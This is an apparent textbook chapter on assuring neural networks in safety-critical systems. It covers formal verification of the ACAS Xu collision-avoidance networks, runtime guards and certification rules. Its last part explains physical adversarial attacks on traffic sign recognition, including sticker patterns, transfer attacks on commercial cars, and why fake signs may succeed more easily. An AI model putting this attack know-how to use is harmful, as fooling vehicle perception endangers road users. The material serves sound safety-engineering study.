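ACAS Xu has seven inputs:

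| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the two aircraft |
| τ | Time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

The last two inputs select the network. Five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ make 45 combinations. The selected network takes the other five inputs. It has 300 units in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters, compared with 7.5 million in SMIRK's detector.

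Each network returns five scores, one per advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second.

ACAS Xu is an unusual learned component because the table defines what the networks should do. SMIRK's developers had no such reference for recognising pedestrians. But nobody has specified the values a network should produce between the table's entries. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues did not think this could rule out faulty advice between the tested points.

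### How Reluplex finds a proof

Each hidden unit in these networks calculates a weighted sum *z* of its inputs, then outputs max(0, *z*). The unit is active if *z* is positive and inactive otherwise. The function bends at zero but is linear on either side. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is linear, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method can determine whether any input satisfies a given set of linear conditions.

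Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues, proves a property by searching for a counterexample. It combines the permitted input range, the network's equations and the negation of the property. If no input satisfies all three, the property holds throughout the range.

An invented network with two units shows the principle. The input *x* is the intruder's distance in kilometres, and the output *y* is the score for "clear of conflict":

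h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the score must not fall below 1 at any distance from 0 to 3 kilometres. The solver looks for a distance at which *y* is less than 1. Each unit has two states, so there are four cases.

| h₁ | h₂ | Distances | Output | Can y be below 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | active | 0 to 1 km | y = 2 − x | No, the lowest value is 1 |
| active | active | 1 to 2 km | y = (x − 1) + (2 − x) = 1 | No |
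| active | inactive | 2 to 3 km | y = x − 1 | No, the lowest value is 1 |
| inactive | inactive | none, since x cannot be both below 1 and above 2 | y = 0 | No such distance exists |

None of the cases contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many distances in the range. If the requirement were instead that *y* never exceeds 1.5, the solver would find a counterexample in the first case, such as *x* = 0.2, where *y* is 1.8.

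With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast for every network and property. In practice, Reluplex can skip most of the cases by calculating bounds for each unit, which often show whether the unit is active. In the example, if the distance can only be between 0 and 0.9 kilometres, the first unit is always inactive and the second always active, so neither needs splitting.

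Reluplex also postpones splitting units into their two cases. It treats the sum that enters a unit and the value that leaves it as separate variables, allows them to be temporarily inconsistent, and then corrects them. It splits a unit only after correcting it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

### Results on the prototype

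Katz and colleagues first gave eight simple queries to Reluplex and to general-purpose solvers. Two logic solvers, Z3 and CVC4, solved none within four hours. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. The team then used Reluplex to check ten properties of the networks.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
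| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no result for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. In two situations with the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
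| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 each | proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | no result | not stated |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false | 11 hours |

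The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the table that had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The new parameters would need new proofs.

The result for property 2 is harder to interpret. The researchers found that 35 networks violated it, then decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. That may be a reasonable design, but they made the decision after seeing the result. People still have to judge whether the property the solver checks is the right one.

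### What the proofs leave open

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but Reluplex rounds its calculations because using exact fractions would usually take at least ten times as long. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct result. The computer on the aircraft also rounds, so if two scores are almost equal, it may choose a different advisory from the one in the proof. Engineers could reduce this risk by proving that the correct advisory's score beats the others by more than the largest possible rounding error.

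Each proof also covers only one output at one moment. Suppose a proof guarantees "strong right" in some situation. Two seconds later the aircraft has turned 6 degrees, the intruder may have turned too, and ACAS Xu may have switched to another of its 45 networks. None of the ten properties rules out "strong left" at that point. A proof that the aircraft do not collide would have to include their movements, the delay before each turn and assumptions about what the intruder does. Other researchers had already looked for collision-free regions in a table-based version of ACAS X, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two methods.

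Finally, somebody has to **write down the property** to be proved. This is feasible for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities, so "near and approaching from the left" becomes a range of distances and a range of angles. SMIRK's inputs are pixels, and nobody can list the pixel values that make up all pictures of pedestrians. For image networks, researchers usually prove instead that small changes to a particular picture do not change the answer, which is mainly a defence against attacks.

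### Verification in 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the results for 13 tools.

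ACAS Xu has become one of the easier benchmarks. The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which gives 186 tasks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all of them. They proved the property in 139 tasks and found counterexamples in the other 47. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1. Better hardware explains part of the difference, but the methods have also improved. The leading tools now calculate bounds for many units at once on a graphics processor and split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

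| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of small control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

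The largest network for indoor objects is almost the size of SMIRK's detector, but the proofs cover very small changes, such as a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of progress, because a proof for a large network may apply to hardly more than one picture. Some tasks at this size also remain unsolved. The best tool solved 38 of 60 tasks that the organisers had chosen partly for their difficulty.

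The benchmark for control systems addresses the restriction to single outputs by combining the controller, the equations of motion and the safety conditions into one network. A tool can then prove that a system which starts in a safe region stays there. Three tools solved all 12 tasks, though half of the answers were counterexamples rather than proofs. The proofs hold only if the equations of motion are right. The systems in the benchmark have at most six state variables.

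Another way to write properties is to use a second network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. Researchers can then specify a range of distances instead of pixel values. The best tools solved 20 of 21 tasks of this kind, but such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

Eight of the tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance, so they recognise a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. This check is weaker if the tools share code. For example, the winner and a simple tool entered as a baseline use the same library to calculate bounds, and an error in it could cause both to miss the same counterexample.

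Vibecheck, the tool in second place, was largely the work of an AI programming assistant, which its developers used for two months. The tool had no recorded wrong answers. An assessor would still want stronger evidence than a good competition result, whether a person or an AI system had written the tool. Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a longer-term goal, requiring tools to output their proofs. A small, separate program could then check every step, and the assessor would need to trust only that program.

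### Guarding a component that nobody has proved safe

If engineers cannot verify a network, they can limit the harm it can do, which is the preferred approach in ISO/IEC TR 5469. A **runtime monitor** checks the network during operation and overrides it or switches it off when the network breaches set limits.

In the **Simplex architecture** (unrelated to the simplex method), a complex controller normally operates the machine while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simpler controller if the complex one brings the machine too close to danger. It must switch while the simpler controller can still recover, which may be well before anything has visibly gone wrong.

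A supervisor that enforces limits is simpler still. For ACAS Xu, it could override "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead and too close. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 50 metres per second each, and ours has to move 300 metres to the side. A strong turn of 3 degrees (0.0524 radians) per second follows a circle of radius

R = 50 / 0.0524 ≈ 955 m

After turning through an angle α, the aircraft has moved R(1 − cos α) to the side. This distance reaches 300 metres at about 47 degrees, after almost 16 seconds. In that time the two aircraft come about 1.5 kilometres closer. Allowing another 2 seconds for delays, the supervisor must act while they are still at least 1.7 kilometres apart.

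Engineers can check this calculation by hand, and the supervisor can repeat it throughout the encounter. But it assumes that the intruder keeps flying straight. If the intruder turns the same way, acting at 1.7 kilometres may be too late. A larger limit would allow for this but cause more unnecessary turns.

### Two models and a shared cause

The third approach, **diverse redundancy**, uses two or more different models for the same task. Suppose two models each miss 1 percent of dangerous intruders, and the aircraft turns if either of them gives a warning. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss is

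0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 = 0.01%

Now suppose a tenth of each model's misses have a cause that affects both, such as an unusual flight path that was missing from the training data. The probability becomes

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.11%

This is eleven times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A third model with the same weakness would barely help, since the result would still be 0.1 percent. Reducing the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth of the misses would lower the result for two models to about 0.02 percent.

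Two different kinds of network may still fail in the same situations. If both learn from the ACAS Xu table, both will probably reproduce a bad score in it. Two detectors trained on SMIRK's pictures would both lack examples of construction workers. Engineers can measure these shared failures by testing the models together. In 100,000 dangerous encounters, they would expect 10 joint misses if the models are independent and about 108 under the assumptions of the second calculation. But this works only if the tests include the situations that both models handle badly.

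A second model also adds false alarms. If each model gives a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless encounters, independently of the other, the pair gives false alarms in almost 2 percent of them.

### Trusting the component or trusting its guards

*Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two ways of justifying confidence in an AI system. In the "trustworthy" perspective, developers try to show that the AI component itself deserves trust. In the "dependability" perspective, they trust it as little as possible and rely on simpler guards around it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second but regard the two as ends of a spectrum, because many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings.

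Guarding the network with a supervisor can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the network gives a dangerous advisory at most once in 1,000 hours, and the supervisor fails to correct at most one in 1,000 of these. If the failures are independent, a dangerous advisory gets through at most once in a million hours. To support each figure with 95 percent confidence, engineers need about 3,000 failure-free hours for the network and about 3,000 interventions by the supervisor, all successful. Without the supervisor, they would need about 3 million failure-free hours for the network. The supervisor's tests also remain valid after developers retrain the network, unless retraining changes the kinds of mistakes the supervisor has to correct.

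This calculation needs evidence of independence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) argues that the steps in a safety argument should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and notes that this can require additional evidence. Engineers would have to show that the supervisor works in the situations where the network fails, even if both use the same distance sensor. Testing the network and the supervisor on separate days would not be enough.

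The strongest argument for assuring the component is that a guard can act only on the inputs it receives. ACAS Xu's supervisor receives distances and speeds as numbers, so it can be conventional software. A guard for SMIRK would need another pedestrian detector, and engineers would then have to justify trust in that detector too. The guard could instead brake for everything the radar detects, but this would cause ghost braking.

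Guards can also introduce dangerous failures, as SMIRK's autoencoder did with the construction worker. Many guards depend on a safe state, such as a stopped press, but an aircraft in flight has to keep moving and may turn from one intruder towards another.

For ACAS Xu, a supervisor seems the better protection against the most obvious mistakes, and proofs can show that the network will not make certain mistakes. For a camera system that has to detect people, most of the justification must still concern the component itself.

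### What aviation authorities propose

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. For example, an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need qualification if people rely on those outputs in safety-related work without such a check.

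EASA distinguishes four levels according to the relationship between the AI system and its human user. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information without any link to decisions | A program sorts recorded flight data for a later study |
| 1 | Assists a person | A network recommends a turn, and a remote pilot decides |
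| 2 | Cooperates with a person and can act automatically under human oversight | The aircraft turns by itself while a remote pilot watches and can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The aircraft avoids others with nobody watching |

The same 45 networks could therefore belong to different levels on different aircraft.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), they are the first part of a two-stage proposal and cover AI-based assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). EASA also writes concept papers with technical guidance, and already applies the first two to individual certification projects through special conditions.

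EASA published the next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The paper adds Level 3 and also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. At Level 3 the human user may be far away or absent, so developers can no longer rely on a person to correct the system's mistakes. More of the evidence must therefore come from the component and its automatic guards.

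EASA's framework asks for evidence on four themes:

- **AI assurance:** the system works safely within its stated operational domain, and its data are suitable and representative.
- **Transparency and explainability:** users and authorities can understand the system's purpose, limits and outputs well enough for their roles.
- **Human oversight:** people have a workable role, including training, alerts and a way to override the system.
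- **Ethics and public acceptance:** developers consider fairness and public confidence.

EASA notes that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, as the Tempe crash illustrates. The agency's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities gives them useful questions, such as whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, but no numerical limits for failures or amounts of test data. An applicant with a network like those in ACAS Xu would still have to agree with the authority on which properties to prove and how to cover the rest.

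A joint industry committee of SAE, a US-based engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, is drafting a standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324). The drafts concentrate on models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use. The ACAS Xu networks fit this description, since the table supplied the correct score for every training example, but an agent that learns by trial and error does not.

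## Attacks on traffic sign recognition

SMIRK sometimes missed the construction worker because of his clothes, but nobody had chosen those clothes to cause the error. An attacker looks for an input that a model gets wrong and puts it in front of the camera. Traffic signs are an obvious target because they stand unguarded beside public roads. Researchers have made their own sign recognition models misread signs by adding a few stickers, but similar attacks on production cars have mostly failed.

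### How a small change flips an answer

An **adversarial example** is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, define it for a classifier *f* with parameters θ and an input *x* whose correct label is *y*. The altered input *x′* must be close to *x* by some measure of distance and meet one of two conditions:

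f(x′; θ) ≠ y (untargeted: any wrong answer will do)

f(x′; θ) = y* (targeted: the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, y*)

A common measure is the Euclidean distance. If δ = x′ − x is the list of changes to the pixels, the distance is ‖δ‖ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

An invented example with a linear model shows why a small change can be enough. The model takes a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score, and classifies the picture as a stop sign if the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a picture of a stop sign scores 1.5.

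The attacker makes every pixel with a positive weight 0.02 brighter and every pixel with a negative weight 0.02 darker. A person would hardly notice, because 0.02 is about 5 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary picture. But all the changes push the score in the same direction:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5, and the model no longer detects a stop sign. If the changes were the same size but randomly positive or negative, most of them would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02. A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still be easy to attack.

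For a linear model, the shortest distance to a different answer is the absolute value of the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Here that is 1.5 / (0.01 × √10,000) = 1.5. A sticker might cover only 400 of the pixels but change each of them by 0.5. This lowers the score by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2, which is enough to change the answer, and the distance is 0.5 × √400 = 10.

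Deep networks often behave approximately linearly close to a given image, although they are nonlinear overall. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker who has the model can keep the parameters fixed, calculate how the loss depends on each pixel, and change the pixels to increase the loss. Researchers described attacks on linear spam filters in 2004 and on neural networks in 2013, according to the NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

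### Stickers on a stop sign

A change of 0.02 per pixel is unlikely to survive printing, photographing and a change of viewing angle. Eykholt and colleagues therefore looked for larger alterations that would work from many positions. They photographed signs under varied conditions, added artificial changes in brightness and position, and used a program to search for a single pattern that fooled the model in all the pictures. They restricted the pattern to printable colours and, for the stickers, to areas that looked like graffiti, which most people ignore.

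The attack targeted two classifiers built for the experiment. The first recognised 17 types of American sign and classified 91 percent of its test images correctly. The second was trained on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and reached 95.7 percent. The attack was meant to make the first classifier read a stop sign as "speed limit 45" and the second read it as "speed limit 80".

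The team photographed the altered signs from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They also mounted a smartphone on a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) away, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

| Alteration | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success in video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
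| Printed poster of a whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The results show that an attacker with full access to a model can print an alteration that makes it misclassify a sign from many distances and angles. The experiments did not test whether a car would drive through an altered stop sign, because neither model controlled a car and the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the stickers made one model output the intended speed limit in 70 percent of cases and the other in 60 percent. The models still failed to recognise the stop sign in 90 and 100 percent of cases, respectively.

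A car also needs a detector to find the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) challenged Eykholt and colleagues on this point. They answered that detectors were outside the scope of their experiment, but that an improved version of their method had fooled one. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that altered speed limit signs had consistently fooled the recognition system of a commercial car on the road.

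### Four cars on a rooftop

An attack that succeeds against one car might have done so by chance or because of a weakness specific to that car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from model year 2023 or 2024, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and say only that the four are among these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the country in 2023. This estimate may be too high because it counts all sales of each brand, although they tested only one model per brand.

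Wang and colleagues did not know how the cars' software worked, so they made patterns that hid signs from two publicly available detectors and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars. This is called a **transfer attack**. They used three published methods, including one from the research group that made the stop sign stickers. Nobody had released the code for these methods, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers.

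The tests took place on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph, the limit on the roof. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed the information. Three methods and two detectors gave six patterns for each car and type of sign.

| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Car remembers signs |
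|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| C2 | stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67 percent) worked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent for transfer to other models. One of the three methods had worked on a commercial car, according to its inventors, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

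Both successful patterns hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, while the other 28 combinations of pattern and car failed every time, a difference that the average does not show. With only three runs per combination, however, the individual success rates remain uncertain. If the runs are independent, a combination that fails three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and one that succeeds three times could have a rate as low as 37 percent. The 84 failed runs together make it unlikely that these patterns work well on cars in general, but they are weak evidence about any one pattern on any one car.

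The low speed may also have helped the cars recognise the sign. At 5 mph a car needs about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so its camera had much more time to capture an image in which the pattern did not work.

### Cars that remember signs

Even a brief detection matters because many cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

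For an attacker who wants to hide a sign, this is bad news, since the pattern has to work throughout the approach. For one who wants a car to see a sign that isn't there, a single detection may be enough. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If an attack works in each stretch with probability *x*, independently of the others, the probabilities of overall success are

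hiding a real sign: xᵐ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds in 3 percent of approaches and faking in 97 percent. Earlier studies would have reported 50 percent for both attacks, because they averaged over individual frames.

The researchers then applied this reasoning to measurements on research models. Stickers in the style of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded in 56.8 percent of frames but only 6.6 percent of approaches, even though the attacker knew the model. Another method for hiding signs succeeded in 87.1 percent of frames and 45.1 percent of approaches, but its counterpart for faking signs reached 87.6 percent.

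These figures assume that the stretches are independent. However, the same pattern on the same sign in the same light is likely to work or fail in several stretches together, much as SMIRK's misses came in clusters. A hiding attack with a 90 percent chance of working in each of five stretches would succeed in 59 percent of approaches if the stretches are independent, but in 90 percent if its failures always coincide. The formula may therefore underestimate the success rate of hiding attacks and overestimate that of fake signs.

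Memory does not fully explain the rooftop results either. Wang and colleagues suggest it as one possible reason for the many failures, but both successful attacks were on a car with sign memory, and none of the six patterns worked on the only car without it. Differences between the detectors could matter more, but nobody outside the manufacturers can check this because the software is secret. Although the team's analysis suggests that fake signs are the greater danger, the team did not test them on the cars.

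### Average errors and chosen inputs

Functional safety relies on rates. For a learned component, the average error rate adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

average error = Σ P(x) · [f(x; θ) ≠ y]

The bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. P(x) is the probability of meeting input *x* in normal use. An attacker replaces this distribution with a single input for which the bracket is 1. Even an excellent average does not indicate how hard such an input is to find.

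Suppose a model misses one stop sign in 10,000, and 2,000 cars using this model pass a stop sign at a junction every day. Without an attack, about one car every five days misses the sign. If somebody attaches a pattern to the sign that always makes the model miss it, all 2,000 cars miss it on the first day. A second camera with the same software would not help, since it would record the same pattern.

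The sticker experiment shows this gap. The classifier trained on German signs recognised 99.4 percent of the researchers' own 181 photographs of stop signs, yet it classified the stop sign with stickers as a speed limit sign from 12 of 15 positions. Testing on more photographs of ordinary stop signs would have made the 99.4 percent estimate more precise but would not have revealed this weakness.

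The same reasoning applies to the 6.67 percent in the study of commercial cars, because an attacker can choose the car and the pattern. Anyone who tried the six stop sign patterns on C2 would have found two that worked in every run.

### Rating the altered sign

A failure rate cannot describe an attacker, so security engineers assess how much damage an attack could do and how much effort it would take. They first need to know which attacks to consider. The NIST report has separate taxonomies of attacks for generative AI, which produces text or images, and predictive AI, which includes sign recognition. The taxonomy for predictive AI classifies attacks along four dimensions.

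| Dimension | Main options | Stop sign stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | Commercial cars (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | training or deployment | deployment | deployment |
| Goal | disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy | integrity | integrity |
| Capability | control of training data, model, source code or inputs; ability to query the model | control of inputs | control of inputs |
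| Knowledge | full (white-box), partial (grey-box) or minimal (black-box) | white-box | black-box |

In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that alter a deployed model's inputs **evasion attacks**. Attacks on the training data, known as poisoning, happen at an earlier stage and need different defences. The taxonomy helps engineers notice attacks they might have overlooked, but Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't recommend how much risk to tolerate, because this depends on the application.

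For road vehicles, the assessment follows ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 cybersecurity engineering standard. Its threat analysis and risk assessment starts with an asset, here the correctness of the sign recognition output. Analysts then describe a damage scenario, such as an automated car that drives into a junction without stopping and hits a crossing car. They rate the damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Here, safety damage would be severe because people could die, while privacy damage would be negligible. If the car only displays signs to a driver, who can still see the real signs, analysts could justify a lower safety rating.

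Next, they describe the attack path and rate its feasibility as high, medium, low or very low. One method in the standard considers five factors. The assessments below are illustrative.

| Factor | Altered stop sign |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Probably days or weeks to make the patterns; testing 14 signs on one car took Wang and colleagues over two hours |
| Expertise | Considerable knowledge of machine learning, but little if somebody publishes ready-made patterns |
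| Knowledge of the vehicle | Only public information for the two patterns that worked |
| Opportunity | Good, since the sign stands unguarded by the road |
| Equipment | A printer and a borrowed or rented car for testing |

These entries suggest medium or high feasibility. Analysts combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, which would be near the top of the scale for severe damage. The manufacturer then has to decide whether to avoid, reduce, share (for example through insurance) or accept the risk. It also has to repeat the assessment when circumstances change, for instance if somebody posts a working pattern online.

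A threat analysis should cover simple sabotage, adversarial patterns, and paint or dirt that nobody designed to fool a model. A vandal can cause a crash at a junction without machine learning by putting a bag over the stop sign or stealing it, which takes a few minutes and also misleads human drivers. Real attackers seem to prefer simple means. In a study summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers examined 100 adversarial examples sent to a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating an optimal change. However, a missing sign is easy to notice, whereas people may mistake an adversarial pattern for graffiti and leave it there for weeks.

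### Training on attacks

One way to reduce the risk is **adversarial training**, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the results. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the original pictures. Adversarial training makes the loss small for the worst permitted change to each picture:

minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ max ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ), where the maximum covers all changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

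In each round, a program searches for a change δ, no larger than *r*, that makes the model's answer as bad as possible. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the correct answer to the altered picture. For a stop sign, the developers could paste stickers into the pictures instead of limiting the size of the change.

The search has to run repeatedly as the model changes, so training takes a lot of computation. The trained model usually loses some accuracy on unaltered pictures, so a safety engineer may have to accept more ordinary errors in exchange for fewer successful attacks. The search also may not find the worst change, so a stronger attack may still succeed. According to Cohen and colleagues, one can usually say only that a specific attack did not find an adversarial example for a model trained in this way.

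Many defences that seemed effective at first have failed. Vassilev and colleagues report that one group bypassed 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples and another bypassed 13 defences. Both groups tailored their attacks to the defences, as a real attacker would. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a test in which the attacker did not know how the model was defended.

### What a certificate covers

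**Randomized smoothing** provides a guarantee instead. The system adds random noise to each of many copies of a picture, classifies every copy with the model and outputs the most common result. A small deliberate change to the picture has little effect on this result because the added noise is much larger.

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a noisy copy with probability at least *p*, where *p* is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change smaller than the radius

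R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the final answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value stays below with probability *p*.

The proof uses the worst model consistent with *p*, which is linear, like the one in the earlier example. If an attacker moves the picture a distance *d* straight towards this model's boundary, the probability of the correct answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This probability stays above one half for every *d* smaller than R, so the correct answer keeps its majority.

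With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so

R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58

Now suppose a sticker changes 3,000 pixel values by 0.5 each. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so this is a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels. The distance is

√(3,000 × 0.5²) ≈ 27

This is about 47 times the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover the sticker, though the sticker may still fail to fool the model. The certificate would cover a change to the same 3,000 values only if each changed by less than about 0.01, or roughly three brightness levels.

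More noise would enlarge the radius, but a radius of 27 at the same probability would require a σ of almost 12. Since the whole range from black to white is only 1, noise that strong would make the picture unrecognisable. Much weaker noise already causes serious problems. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Noise σ | Correct without an attack | Radius | Correct and certified at this radius |
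|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The method also takes a lot of computing. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the system has to estimate it from noisy copies of the picture. Even if the network gives the same answer for every copy, establishing p ≥ 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 690 copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each ImageNet picture, which took 110 seconds on their graphics processor. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. A manufacturer could certify test pictures in advance, but these certificates would not apply to the new pictures a car takes on the road.

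A certificate for stickers would have to cover large changes confined to a small area of the image. Researchers have extended randomized smoothing to sets of changes other than a simple ball, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), but others have proved that the method has limits. For now, it is better suited to faint changes spread across a digital image than to objects stuck on a sign.

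### Maps, other sensors and tracking

A car can also compare the model's output with information from a separate source. Such a source may be unaffected by the sticker, unlike a runtime monitor that uses only the same camera image.

**Tracking over time** requires the least extra effort, since the car already takes many pictures of each sign. A simple majority vote would not have stopped the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, which fooled the classifiers in more than 80 percent of video frames. The rule for storing a sign also determines which attack becomes easier. The following figures assume five independent stretches and an attack that works in half of them on average.

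| The car stores a sign after seeing it in | Hiding a real sign succeeds | Faking a sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 of 5 stretches | 3% | 97% |
| at least 2 of 5 stretches | 19% | 81% |
| at least 3 of 5 stretches | 50% | 50% |

No rule in the table works well against both attacks, so designers have to decide which error is more dangerous for each type of sign.

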